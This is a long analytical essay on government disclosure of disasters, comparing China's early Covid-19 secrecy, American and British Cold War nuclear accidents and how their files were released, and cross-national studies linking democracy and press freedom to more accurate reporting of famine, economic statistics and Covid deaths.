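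| 11–12 January | The authorities close a Shanghai laboratory | That laboratory's team releases the genome; Wuhan reports 41 cases and the first death |
| 14–15 January | Beijing orders officials to prepare for a pandemic | A China CDC official calls the risk of sustained human-to-human spread low |
| 20 January | Experts brief the cabinet | A government expert confirms human-to-human spread |

### The delayed genome

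Other countries needed the genome to develop tests and recognise their own cases. On 3 January the National Health Commission, which had replaced the health ministry, sent laboratories a confidential notice. It forbade them to publish anything about the virus without permission and told them to hand over or destroy their samples.

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, had the sequence by 5 January. He warned the commission that the virus resembled SARS and was probably infectious. He also submitted the sequence to GenBank, an American public database, where it awaited review. On 11 January an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes, posted it on an open website on behalf of Zhang's team. According to Kang, China CDC and two other state institutions then worked overnight to release their own sequences on 12 January. The Congressional Research Service dates that release to 11 January.

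On 12 January the Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". They gave no reason, so the link to his publication is an inference, though Kang reports that the release had angered officials at China CDC. Pressure on researchers may have begun earlier. An Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) found that by 6 January health officials in Beijing had closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus and barred other researchers from working with him.

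Some scientists thought the wait was reasonable, because a wrong answer can do more harm than a delay. Some Chinese researchers had first blamed SARS on chlamydia, a bacterium. But by 5 January three state laboratories had independent sequences to compare, and the laboratories released theirs within about a day of Zhang's team publishing, which suggests they had been waiting mainly for permission.

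The delay held up scientists in Thailand. On 8 January Thai airport staff stopped a feverish woman arriving from Wuhan, and by the next day scientists in Bangkok had part of the genome of the virus she carried. They could not show that it was the Wuhan virus, because China had published nothing to compare it with. When they could compare their sequence with Zhang's, the two matched exactly.

WHO announced the Thai case on 13 January, and the Chinese leadership changed course the next day. Thailand's detection of the case had pushed China to act sooner, much as Sweden's detection of radiation pushed the Soviet Union after Chernobyl.

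### Six days in January

On 14 January Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. According to a memo obtained by the Associated Press, he called the outbreak "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003". He said clusters of cases suggested that the virus might be spreading between people, and told every region to prepare for a pandemic. China CDC declared its highest-level emergency the next day. The commission also sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions marked "not to be publicly disclosed".

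The public heard a milder assessment on 15 January, when Li Qun, the head of China CDC's emergency centre, told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. The same day, China CDC appointed him to lead a group planning its emergency response. On 18 January more than 40,000 households in Wuhan held an annual banquet. Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his part in fighting SARS, warned the public on 20 January, confirming on television that the virus was passing between people and had infected medical staff. Xi Jinping, China's leader, made his first public comments about the outbreak that day.

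These six days are the clearest evidence of concealment by the central government, because Ma's private assessment was much graver than Li's public one. The concealment was incomplete, since Wuhan's health commission had said publicly on 15 January that it could not rule out limited spread between people. Ray Yip, who once headed the US Centers for Disease Control's office in China, told the Associated Press that officials were "doing the right thing" in private and that the delay was "not an unreasonable" one. Another epidemiologist, Benjamin Cowling, pointed out that a premature alarm can make the public lose trust in health officials. But officials could have told people that they were preparing for the worst without claiming it was certain.

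### Who held back the warning?

Many people blamed local officials, and the case counts partly support that view. Wuhan's health commission published no updates while the city's annual congress met from 6 to 10 January. It reported no new infections during the provincial congress, which opened on 12 January, then announced four on 17 January, after the congress had closed. Kang found that China CDC's internal bulletins listed no new cases for almost two weeks, although hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals.

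There are partly innocent explanations for the timing, though it looks suspicious. The count fell from 59 cases to 41 when Wuhan switched from counting unexplained pneumonia to counting infections with the new virus. Officials confirmed a case only after a Beijing laboratory had sequenced the patient's sample. They eased this rule and distributed test kits only after the Thai case.

Wuhan had alerted Beijing on 31 December. On 12 January Yuen Kwok-yung, a microbiologist working in Shenzhen, confirmed the virus in six members of one family. He said he had told disease control offices at every level, including Beijing, yet the internal figures did not change. Kang leaves open whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said the law stopped him from disclosing information without authorisation.

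Central control of information explains more of the record. Beijing issued the order on samples and publication. China CDC had no authority to warn the public, and it hid the emergency level it declared on 6 January even from many of its own staff. Professional rivalry made the secrecy worse, because some of the agency's researchers reportedly wanted to publish first.

Officials were also uncertain about the new disease. Two teams of experts from Beijing visited Wuhan in early January and found no clear sign that it was spreading between people. Some China CDC researchers thought it might resemble MERS, a related disease that does not pass easily from person to person.

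But suppressed reports had helped create that uncertainty. The researchers were reassured partly because Wuhan was reporting no new cases. The experts looked for severe illness among people who had visited a seafood market linked to the first patients, so they missed milder cases and people infected elsewhere. More than half a dozen doctors and nurses fell ill while the second team was in the city. Because frightened staff reported less, the experts saw fewer cases, and officials could say, more or less sincerely, that they had no clear evidence.

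Uncertainty is a reasonable explanation for cautious public statements in the first days of January. It doesn't explain why the authorities punished doctors or banned publication, and it is a weak excuse for what officials told the public after 14 January.

### The Chinese government's account

The government denies suppressing information. The National Health Commission told the Associated Press that it had published information in an "open, transparent, responsible and timely manner". It said it had called the teleconference on 14 January because of the Thai case and the risk of spread during New Year travel.

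China's official history of the outbreak is a white paper called "Fighting COVID-19: China in Action". According to *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*, it begins with a hospital's report on 27 December. It records that Wuhan's public notice on 31 December advised people to wear masks in public and avoid crowded, poorly ventilated places. China's official timelines say that it began regularly informing WHO on 3 January and had briefed the US government 30 times by 3 February. They date China CDC's sequencing of the genome to 7 January, although the agency's own experts later gave the date as 3 January in a medical journal. The timelines omit the sequencing by Zhang Yongzhen's team.

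Officials have also defended the order on samples, saying that they wanted to prevent an accidental release of an unknown virus and had given samples to four state laboratories to obtain consistent results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). Safety is a good reason to control dangerous samples, but it doesn't seem to justify withholding a genetic sequence.

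The strongest evidence in the Chinese government's defence is that it told some outsiders early. On 3 January Gao Fu, the director of China CDC, described the outbreak to his American counterpart, Robert Redfield, who alerted the US health secretary. The next day the United States offered to send experts, and it repeated the offer twice that month, but none went until two US government scientists joined a WHO mission in February.

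### WHO's public praise

Throughout January WHO praised China's openness, but WHO officials complained in private. In recordings obtained by the Associated Press, Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said the government was sharing information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, compared the situation with SARS and said the Democratic Republic of Congo had been more cooperative over Ebola.

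The recordings suggest that WHO flattered the government to get more information from it. WHO officials worried that if they applied pressure, they would lose access and get Chinese scientists into trouble. That approach may have been sensible, but people who relied on WHO's public statements got a more reassuring picture than its own staff had.

### Comparing 2003 and 2020

China reported the Wuhan outbreak much faster than it had reported SARS. The comparison below uses 16 November 2002 for the first known SARS patient and 8 December 2019, the date Chinese authorities have given, for the first known patient in Wuhan. Doctors from a Wuhan hospital put the first Wuhan case a week earlier.

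| Disclosure lag, from the first known illness | SARS | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| To the first official public report | 87 days | 23 days |
| To official admission of how serious the outbreak was | 155 days | 43 days |

The second row measures the time until Beijing's figures were corrected for SARS, and until human-to-human spread was confirmed for Covid-19. Both rows include time when nobody knew there was a new disease. Counted from Zhang Jixian's report in Wuhan, the Covid-19 lags were only four days in the first row and 24 days in the second.

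The shorter delay still did more harm, because Covid-19 can spread before symptoms appear. China CDC's retrospective data indicate that the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold from 2 to 30 January, doubling about every four days. At that rate, it nearly tripled between the teleconference on 14 January and the public warning on the 20th. SARS infected only 8,096 people worldwide despite the longer delay.

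The reforms had made China better at finding new diseases. A WHO-led group took months to identify the SARS virus, while Chinese laboratories identified the new one within days. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* separates a state's capacity to detect and report an outbreak from its willingness to tell other countries. China's willingness changed less than its capacity. A warning could reach Beijing through the direct reporting system only if a hospital entered it, and in Wuhan officials made staff report to supervisors first.

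Punishing officials afterwards did not solve this. The officials dismissed over SARS in 2003 included the national health minister. In February 2020 the party removed its secretaries for Wuhan and Hubei province, along with the province's two top health officials. A local official could reasonably conclude that it was dangerous both to be responsible for an outbreak and to announce one without permission.

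### What later reviews and treaties changed

The *Second report on progress* (2021) by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. It also found that most other countries failed to act on the information they had. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. In its main report, the panel called February "a lost month" because most governments preferred to wait and see. An earlier warning from China would have helped only governments that were prepared to act on it.

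The panel also criticised the IHR, whose rules on confidentiality and verification it considered too slow for a fast-moving virus. It thought WHO should have told countries to assume human-to-human spread until there was evidence against it.

WHO's members have since changed some of the rules. Amendments to the IHR that took effect in September 2025 created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". In May 2025 the members also adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement, which covers prevention, research, and access to vaccines and other supplies. They left the details of sharing samples and genetic sequences to an annex, which they had to settle before any country could sign. The agreement gives WHO no authority to direct a country's laws or policies, so a government can still keep inspectors away from an outbreak.

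## Have democracies been more open about their military accidents?

In January 2020 Chinese officials admitted there was an outbreak in Wuhan but played down the danger. The American and British governments did something similar with several military accidents during the Cold War. They usually acknowledged a crash or fire within a day or so, often because local people had seen it, but withheld the information the public needed to judge the danger, some of it for half a century.

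### Two hydrogen bombs in North Carolina

Just after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its crew of eight. It was on airborne alert, a practice in which the Air Force kept some armed bombers flying at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each about 260 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, fell from the plane. One came down by parachute almost undamaged, while the other fell freely and broke apart in a waterlogged field.

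Nobody could have hidden the crash. One farmer woke to find his whole field on fire, and the next day's local newspapers reported both bombs. Air Force officials said the bombs were unarmed and there was no danger of radiation, according to ANCHOR's *Bombs over Goldsboro*. Two days after the crash, the nearby air base asked people to return any pieces of the aircraft they had taken, without mentioning that part of a bomb was missing. That part contained uranium, and the Air Force never recovered it. During the search, the hole kept flooding and caving in, and calculations put the missing part about 180 feet down, according to *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*.

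Congress learned much more than the newspapers did. Hansen cites a letter that the Defense Department sent to the chairman of the congressional atomic energy committee on the day of the crash. In March the committee's staff received a technical analysis by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' arming and safety devices.

Sandia's engineers had found that the parachuted bomb had gone through most of the steps it would have taken in a real attack. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out the bomb's safety pins. The bomb's generator then supplied power, its timer ran, its parachute opened and its batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, the impact triggered its firing system, but it did not explode because one switch, which the crew controlled from inside the aircraft, was still set to "safe".

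Parts of this story soon leaked out. In the early 1960s the physicist Ralph Lapp wrote that the fall had set off five of the six safety mechanisms on one of the bombs. ibiblio's *Brush with Catastrophe* recounts how two former officials later supported him. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked at the Pentagon, claimed in 1981 to have seen a classified document confirming Lapp's account. Robert McNamara, who was defense secretary at the time of the crash, said in the early 1980s that the bomb had gone through all but one of its arming steps. Yet the Pentagon's short account of the accident, entered in the Congressional Record by a senator in 1992 and reproduced in ibiblio's *First Things First* (2000), did not mention this.

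By then a secret memo supporting Lapp's main claim was 23 years old. Parker Jones, the head of Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, had written it in 1969 as a review of Lapp's account. He corrected several errors but agreed that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Guardian published it in September 2013.

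### How close did the bomb come to exploding?

Michael Maggelet, who has co-written a book on nuclear weapons accidents, answers "Not at all." In *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, Maggelet (2013) points out that the bomb's switch could turn only if the aircraft supplied the right electrical current for long enough. Two crew members in separate positions had to cooperate to send that current, and the bomb's own batteries could not supply it. He adds that two further switches stood between the batteries and the device that fired the detonators.

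Jones thought it credible that a short circuit could send stray current to the line that armed the bomb as an aircraft broke up, in which case the crew's precautions would not matter. There was some evidence for this. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes an internal Sandia film in which engineers say that the same kind of switch had operated by accident in "30-some" other incidents.

Maggelet accepts that there were about three dozen such incidents but considers them harmless, because in each case only the switch moved and the bomb never became ready to fire. He attributes the incidents to loading errors, faulty equipment and mistakes by aircrew, so in most of them the bomb was presumably still attached to its aircraft and its other safety devices had not yet operated. That makes his argument less reassuring, because at Goldsboro most of those devices had operated.

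Hansen's account supports Maggelet on one point, since it records that a second safety switch in the parachuted bomb had not operated either. But according to the National Security Archive (2022), two Sandia reports from February 1961 attribute the bomb's failure to explode to the crew-controlled switch. This suggests the engineers did not think the other switches would have prevented an explosion if the crew's switch had been set to "arm".

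The free-falling bomb has caused further confusion because searchers found its switch in the "armed" position. The bomb was not close to exploding. It fell without a parachute, so its high-voltage battery never started, and the impact that turned the switch also broke its contacts. But it did show that a crash could turn the switch. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), in which the National Security Archive published an earlier version of one of the Sandia reports, first identified this bomb as the one that had come closer to exploding. The Archive corrected the mistake two days later, after hearing from Schlosser.

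Sources disagree even on the number of steps. Jones counted four safety devices, while the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Broken Arrow Incident in Wayne County* (2016) counts eight arming steps. The chance that the last switch would fail matters more, but nobody can calculate it from the published record. "30-some" accidental operations could be a high or a low rate, depending on how many bombs had the switch and how often crews handled them. Hansen's view seems the most reasonable. He thought the bomb could not have exploded with the switch at "safe", but he knew of no other accident that had come as close to a full nuclear explosion.

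### The missile at Damascus

On the evening of 18 September 1980, a maintenance crew was working on a Titan II, a nuclear missile in an underground silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015) reports that the men had forgotten the right wrench and used an unauthorised one that had been serving as a doorstop. Its socket came off, fell down the silo and punctured a fuel tank. The authorities evacuated 1,400 people. At about three the next morning the fuel vapour exploded, killing one airman, David Livingston, and injuring 21 others. The explosion blew off the silo's 740-ton door and threw the warhead clear.

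People nearby knew at once that something terrible had happened, but the Air Force would not say whether a nuclear weapon was involved. Its policy was to neither confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons. In 501 Life's *Titan II anniversary*, a witness at a radio station in nearby Clinton recalls that people packed the building looking for information while others fled north. The Air Force refused to tell the station whether there was nuclear material at the site. Meanwhile, a man on Air Force radio described something, presumably the warhead, as "laying in the ditch" and "all exposed", in traffic that KUAF (2025), an Arkansas public radio station, later broadcast.

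The policy did little to protect the secret, since newspapers could report that Titan missiles usually carried nuclear warheads, but it made it harder for local officials to decide how far away people should go. *N-warhead blown clear*, a newspaper report from that month, reported that the Air Force Secretary, Hans Mark, said a fire could not set off a warhead. The people of Damascus heard this assurance but were not told that Sandia's engineers had worried about the B53 bomb, which was closely related to the Titan's warhead. In the 1970s the engineers had listed the B53 among four weapons that needed urgent attention because they feared an accidental nuclear explosion.

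Earlier in 1980, some of the airmen who worked on the missiles met anonymously with civilian officials to warn that the Air Force was not taking their safety seriously, according to *Countdown to Disaster*, an exhibition by the University of Arkansas at Little Rock. The missile exploded before Arkansas's leaders could act. A congressional inquiry afterwards urged the Air Force to communicate better with local officials, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*.

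The Defense Department later included Damascus in its list of 32 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980. In Drollette (2023), *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, Schlosser challenges the list, citing another declassified document that describes about 1,000 accidents and incidents from 1957 to 1967 alone. He acknowledges that many were trivial, so the gap between the two counts overstates how many serious accidents the list omits. But it does omit some, while half of the accidents it includes could not have caused a nuclear explosion.

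### Accidents that embarrassed an ally

One of the missing accidents happened in January 1961 at Lakenheath, an American air base in England. A fighter pilot started his engines and accidentally dropped his fuel tanks, which caught fire beneath a hydrogen bomb. Firefighters put out the flames before the bomb's conventional explosives could detonate. Schlosser told Drollette that both governments denied the accident had happened.

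The crash at Palomares in 1966 was too public to deny. A B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a refuelling aircraft above the Spanish coast. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs exploded on impact with the ground and scattered plutonium. A third bomb landed largely intact, and the fourth fell into the Mediterranean. The Spanish government did not want the Americans to discuss the nuclear side of the accident, so Air Force press officers spoke of "the thing that is not a bomb" when reporters asked about the search.

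Britain had its own reason to keep information about an accident from Washington. On 10 October 1957 a fire broke out at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. The authorities soon banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland, so the public knew that radioactivity had escaped. Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, completed an inquiry into the fire within weeks.

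The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published a shorter official account but withheld Penney's full report. He was trying to persuade the United States to resume sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain, and he feared that opponents in Congress would use the report against him. Congress changed the law the following year. The published account partly blamed mistakes by the reactor's staff. The public could not see the full findings until January 1988, when the government opened Penney's report under its thirty-year rule.

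### The Green Run

In December 1949, the American plutonium plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactivity so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off. Hanford normally left spent fuel to cool for about three months before dissolving it. By then, less than a thousandth of the fuel's iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days, remained. For the experiment, workers dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days and still contained about a quarter of its iodine-131.

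The workers also bypassed the equipment that normally captured iodine. Around 8,000 curies escaped, about twice as much as planned, and the weather kept much of it near the ground. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland, particularly in children who drink contaminated milk, but nobody warned the people who lived downwind.

The Hanford release was deliberate, although its size was a mistake. It stayed secret for 36 years, until pressure from local campaigners and journalists led the Department of Energy to publish thousands of pages of Hanford's records in 1986. At Goldsboro, Damascus and Windscale, outsiders could see that something had gone wrong and start asking questions, but the people around Hanford had no reason to ask. Outsiders would likewise have little reason to ask about an alarming test result in a classified AI project.

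### Did the insiders learn?

A government might keep the details of an accident secret and still learn from it. The US Navy did so after its nuclear submarine Thresher sank off New England on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. The Navy announced the loss that day but kept most of the inquiry's evidence secret. Investigators concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room and that the crew had then been unable to surface.

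By the end of the year the Navy had set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It requires detailed records of the materials and workmanship in every part that keeps water out or helps a submarine surface. In the half-century before the programme, the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not been certified under SUBSAFE.

The changes after Goldsboro were less complete. Sandia's analysts urged the Air Force to speed up a modification, already under way, to remove the cords that had pulled out the safety pins. The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg told ibiblio that the Kennedy administration also cut back airborne alert flights, and that the accident rate then fell sharply. But the Air Force did not end the flights until another B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland in 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

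After that crash, officials set a new standard for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons. The risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was to be no more than one in a million a year. In the 1970s Sandia's experts concluded that they could not show whether the existing weapons met the standard, because they could not predict how some would behave in a fire or a crash. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements would be enough, since no weapon had ever exploded by accident.

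That reasoning was weak, because the lack of an explosion was poor evidence that the weapons were safe. By Schlosser's count, 16 of the 32 accidents on the official list could not have led to a nuclear explosion. If each of the other 16 had an independent 5% chance of causing one, the chance of no explosion would still have been 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor made a similar mistake about its control rods.

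In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Bill Stevens (2001), a Sandia safety engineer, describes the long argument that followed. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote a letter calling for the government to retire or modify seven types of air-delivered weapon. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly responded by delaying. Sandia's staff then showed officials a board covered with weapon parts burned and crushed in tests. The officials were furious because they saw the display as an attack on how they managed the arsenal.

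The Defense Department accepted some of the recommendations in principle in 1979, but the four weapons that worried Sandia most were still causing concern in 1987. Officials also evaded questions about the warhead on the SRAM, a short-range missile that B-52s carried. This changed only around 1990, when Senator John Glenn took an interest, the heads of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and the Washington Post published the story. By the end of 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently banned crews from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

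The Thresher case differed partly because the Navy owned its submarines and could order the repairs itself, whereas Sandia had to persuade the armed services to change weapons they wanted to keep ready for use. The Navy was also responding to 129 deaths that the public knew about.

Secrecy made Sandia's safety work harder. When the physicist Carl Carlson studied weapon safety there in 1959, the armed services gave him accident data only reluctantly. He recommended that the Defense Department report every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission, but it is unclear whether the department ever fully did so. Stevens and Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's leading safety engineers during the Cold War, had never seen the list of about 1,000 accidents and incidents until Schlosser, a journalist who had obtained it through a public request, showed it to them. They were upset to find accidents on it that they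 had never heard of.

### How the files become public

American agencies must in principle open classified records of lasting historical value when they are 25 years old. They can exempt some information, such as the identity of a spy, for another 25 years or longer. Nuclear weapons information that is secret under the Atomic Energy Act is never opened automatically. An official has to review it and decide to release it. Since 1998 the Kyl-Lott amendment has also required agencies to check other old files for stray nuclear secrets, often page by page. The National Security Archive, which campaigns for the release of government records, calls this programme "disastrous" and blames it for some of the delay in releasing records.

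Anyone can request records instead of waiting for their release. A mandatory declassification review requires an agency to reconsider whether a particular document should stay classified, but the requester must be able to identify the document. The National Security Archive obtained Carlson's 1959 study and a 1987 Sandia history of weapon safety this way. A request under the Freedom of Information Act can cover a whole subject. Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond, but they often take far longer and can still withhold classified passages.

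The Archive requested Stevens's history in March 2014 and published it in November 2022. Stevens had prepared a shorter version at a low classification level so that specialists throughout the government could read it. The Department of Energy raised the classification anyway and removed much of the section on Goldsboro before releasing the history.

A requester who gets no satisfactory answer can sue. Judges seldom overrule an agency on what must stay secret, but they can order it to search its files and meet deadlines. In 2019 James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued the Navy for the Thresher records, and in 2020 a judge ordered the Navy to release them in monthly batches.

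| Event | When the public learned of it | Information withheld | Delay before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Run, 1949 | 1986 | The release itself | 36 years |
| Windscale, 1957 | Within days | The full inquiry report | 30 years |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Within a day | An official document on the last switch | 52 years |
| Thresher, 1963 | The same day | Most of the inquiry's evidence | 57 years |
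| Damascus, 1980 | Within hours | Confirmation of the warhead | At most 7 years |

The upper limit for Damascus comes from an accident list in which the Defense Department acknowledged the warhead. Officials had declassified the list by December 1987. The other delays are about as long as, or longer than, the Soviet government's delays in admitting the Kyshtym and Nedelin explosions. The American and British governments did better at disclosing that an accident had happened, though the table includes only the best-known cases and leaves out accidents that nobody has discovered.

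Early disclosure also helped people learn the rest later. Lapp could write about Goldsboro, and Schlosser could ask for the files, because the bomber crash there was public knowledge. If an accident left no public trace, a researcher would have to find it by chance through a broader request for files. Some accidents may have left no written record either. Schlosser told Drollette that during the Cold War crews rarely wrote down routine mistakes with nuclear weapons, including some that could have led to an explosion.

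## Do press freedom and democracy lead to fuller reporting of disasters?

A few famous American, British and Soviet accidents aren't enough to show whether democracies generally report disasters more fully, but social scientists have also compared many countries. The best-known claim in this field is about famine.

### Sen on famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Elected leaders expect to lose office if voters starve, and newspapers alert the public and the government to hunger. Sen contrasted India, which had avoided major famine since independence in 1947, with China, where tens of millions died around 1960. Chinese newspapers could not report the famine, and local officials had sent Beijing inflated harvest figures, so the leaders were misinformed too.

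Critics reply that Sen's claim depends on definitions. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 had elected governments when food crises killed people there. Sen's defenders can exclude these cases by saying that too few people died or that the democracies worked badly. But if any famine is taken as proof that a democracy wasn't functioning, no evidence could refute the claim. Sen also acknowledged that India had done much less about ordinary malnutrition than about famine, since malnutrition kills slowly and is less newsworthy.

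### Which governments publish honest figures?

One simple measure of openness is whether a government publishes statistics at all. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2014), in *Measuring Transparency*, estimated the openness of 125 countries from 1980 to 2010 by checking which figures each supplied to the World Bank's main collection of economic and social data. Their earlier article, *Democracy and Transparency* (2011), found that democracies publish more.

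Autocrats have a reason to publish less. Where they release more economic data, protests and strikes are more frequent and mass unrest is more likely to bring down the government. But coups are less likely, so a ruler deciding what to publish faces a trade-off like the one in the theory of tolerated media.

A government can also publish false figures. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) checks for this by comparing reported economic growth with satellite measurements of light at night. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and a statistics office can't easily fake the light. If all governments reported honestly, the same increase in light should go with about the same reported growth, after accounting for other differences between countries, but autocracies reported more. Martinez estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about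 35%, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 4% would report about 5.4%.

Martinez explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* that autocracies mostly inflated public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot verify, and avoided inflating trade figures, which other parties can check. This suggests that outside checking matters a great deal, since the same governments were more honest where others could check their figures.

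Statisticians inside a dictatorship may be severely punished for honesty. The Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the leadership disliked the results, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Martinez's paper.

### How quickly do outbreaks become public?

Epidemiologists have measured how long hundreds of outbreaks took to be disclosed. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* recounts a 2010 analysis by Chan and co-authors of 281 outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. A 2016 follow-up by Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, found that discovery and public announcement had gradually become faster, but that progress had slowed. These trends don't show whether democracies did better, because laboratories and communications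 improved under many kinds of government.

*Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links freer newspapers and wider internet use to shorter reporting delays. This is only an association, and countries with free newspapers often have better health services too, which could also explain the shorter delays.

In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop used data on outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014 to try to separate unwillingness to report from lack of capacity, and found evidence that unwillingness matters. Governments have a reason to delay reporting if they expect other states to restrict trade or travel. About a quarter of states did so in response to swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, although WHO says such measures add little protection.

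Under earlier versions of the International Health Regulations, some governments failed to report outbreaks and defended their silence by pointing to the losses of countries that had reported, according to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*. Democracies can lose exports and tourists as easily as dictatorships can, so elections alone don't remove this motive for secrecy. Help for countries that report could offset it. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, which examines meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002, points out that reporting an outbreak can bring vaccines and medical assistance.

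### Why Covid-19 is a better test

Covid-19 struck almost every country within a short period, and researchers could estimate its death toll without relying on official Covid figures. They used excess mortality, the number of deaths above the level expected from earlier years. If a country normally has 10,000 deaths in January and records 13,000 one year, its excess is 3,000. If it reports only 1,000 Covid deaths that month, 2,000 excess deaths remain unexplained.

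Some of that gap may have innocent causes. Some people died of other illnesses because hospitals were overcrowded, and doctors missed Covid in patients they had not tested. But lockdowns prevented some deaths from flu and traffic accidents, which can hide part of the undercount. New Zealand and Norway had fewer deaths than expected.

Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, compared official figures with The Economist's estimates of excess deaths up to late September 2021. They split countries at 0.5 on a democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. The last row of the table is the sum of the two figures above it.

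| Average deaths per 100,000 people | More democratic countries | More autocratic countries |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported Covid deaths | 116 | 39 |
| Estimated undercount | 51 | 152 |
| Implied total | 167 | 191 |

The pandemic was about a third as deadly in autocracies as in democracies according to official figures, but slightly deadlier according to estimates of the actual death toll. Official counts included about 70% of the estimated deaths in the democratic group and only 20% in the autocratic one.

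Regime type doesn't fully explain this difference. The undercount had a correlation of about 0.5 with both weak administration and autocracy. Peru, a democracy, at first counted only deaths of people who had tested positive, although it didn't have enough tests. When it broadened its definition, its official toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764, close to the estimates of excess deaths. Belarus, by contrast, stopped publishing data on deaths from all causes. Hacked government records later suggested that its excess deaths over one year were about 14 times the official Covid toll.

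### Separating falsification from weak counting

Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, tried to account statistically for the innocent explanations of the monthly gap between excess and official deaths from March 2020 to December 2021. They controlled for the infection rate, the population's age, vaccination, income, lockdown strictness and administrative effectiveness.

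In the 93 countries that published total deaths, the gap was 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month larger in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic ones. In a country of 50 million, that would be 6,350 more uncounted deaths every month. Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Serbia were among the countries that contributed most to the pattern. Belarus's is the only government that Neumayer and Plümper say falsified its figures.

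The result became much weaker when democracy was measured with a different score, called Polity, and in a larger sample of 158 countries it was no longer statistically significant. The study also controlled for the recorded infection rate, which a government can keep low by testing few people.

Missing death records cause a further problem. Karlinsky and Kobak had collected records from 103 countries by 2021, but researchers have to estimate the toll in most of the others. The Economist's model uses 121 indicators, including measures of democracy, so some of the correlation that Knutsen and Kolvani found could come from the model itself. The WHO model behind Neumayer and Plümper's larger sample uses official Covid deaths as an input, so it will probably underestimate the toll if a government reports too few Covid deaths and withholds its total deaths. Turkey withheld its total deaths, apparently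 to protect its image among tourists. The result for the 93 countries is therefore the most reliable of these findings, although it leaves out many poor and autocratic countries.

### The 2026 evidence

Karlinsky and Shayo (2026), in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, examined 134 countries, whose governments reported 5.08 million Covid deaths in 2020 and 2021, against an estimated 12.47 million. They counted a government as misreporting only if its figure fell well outside the plausible range. They estimated that 45% to 55% of governments misreported, almost all by reporting too few deaths. King's College London's *Data manipulation concealed true human cost of pandemic, study finds* (2026) says that more than half may have manipulated their data, which is true only at the top of that range.

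Differences in the ability to diagnose and record deaths explained only a small part of the misreporting. Karlinsky contrasts Chile with Russia in JNS's *‘The toll was much higher’*. Both countries collected statistics well, but Chile, where other institutions constrain the government more, reported fairly accurately while Russia did not. He also suspects that some governments chose not to find cases. Belarus and Egypt did few tests even as hospitals described many infections and deaths. A lack of tests can therefore be a form of concealment, and researchers who treat it only as incapacity will underestimate how much governments hid.

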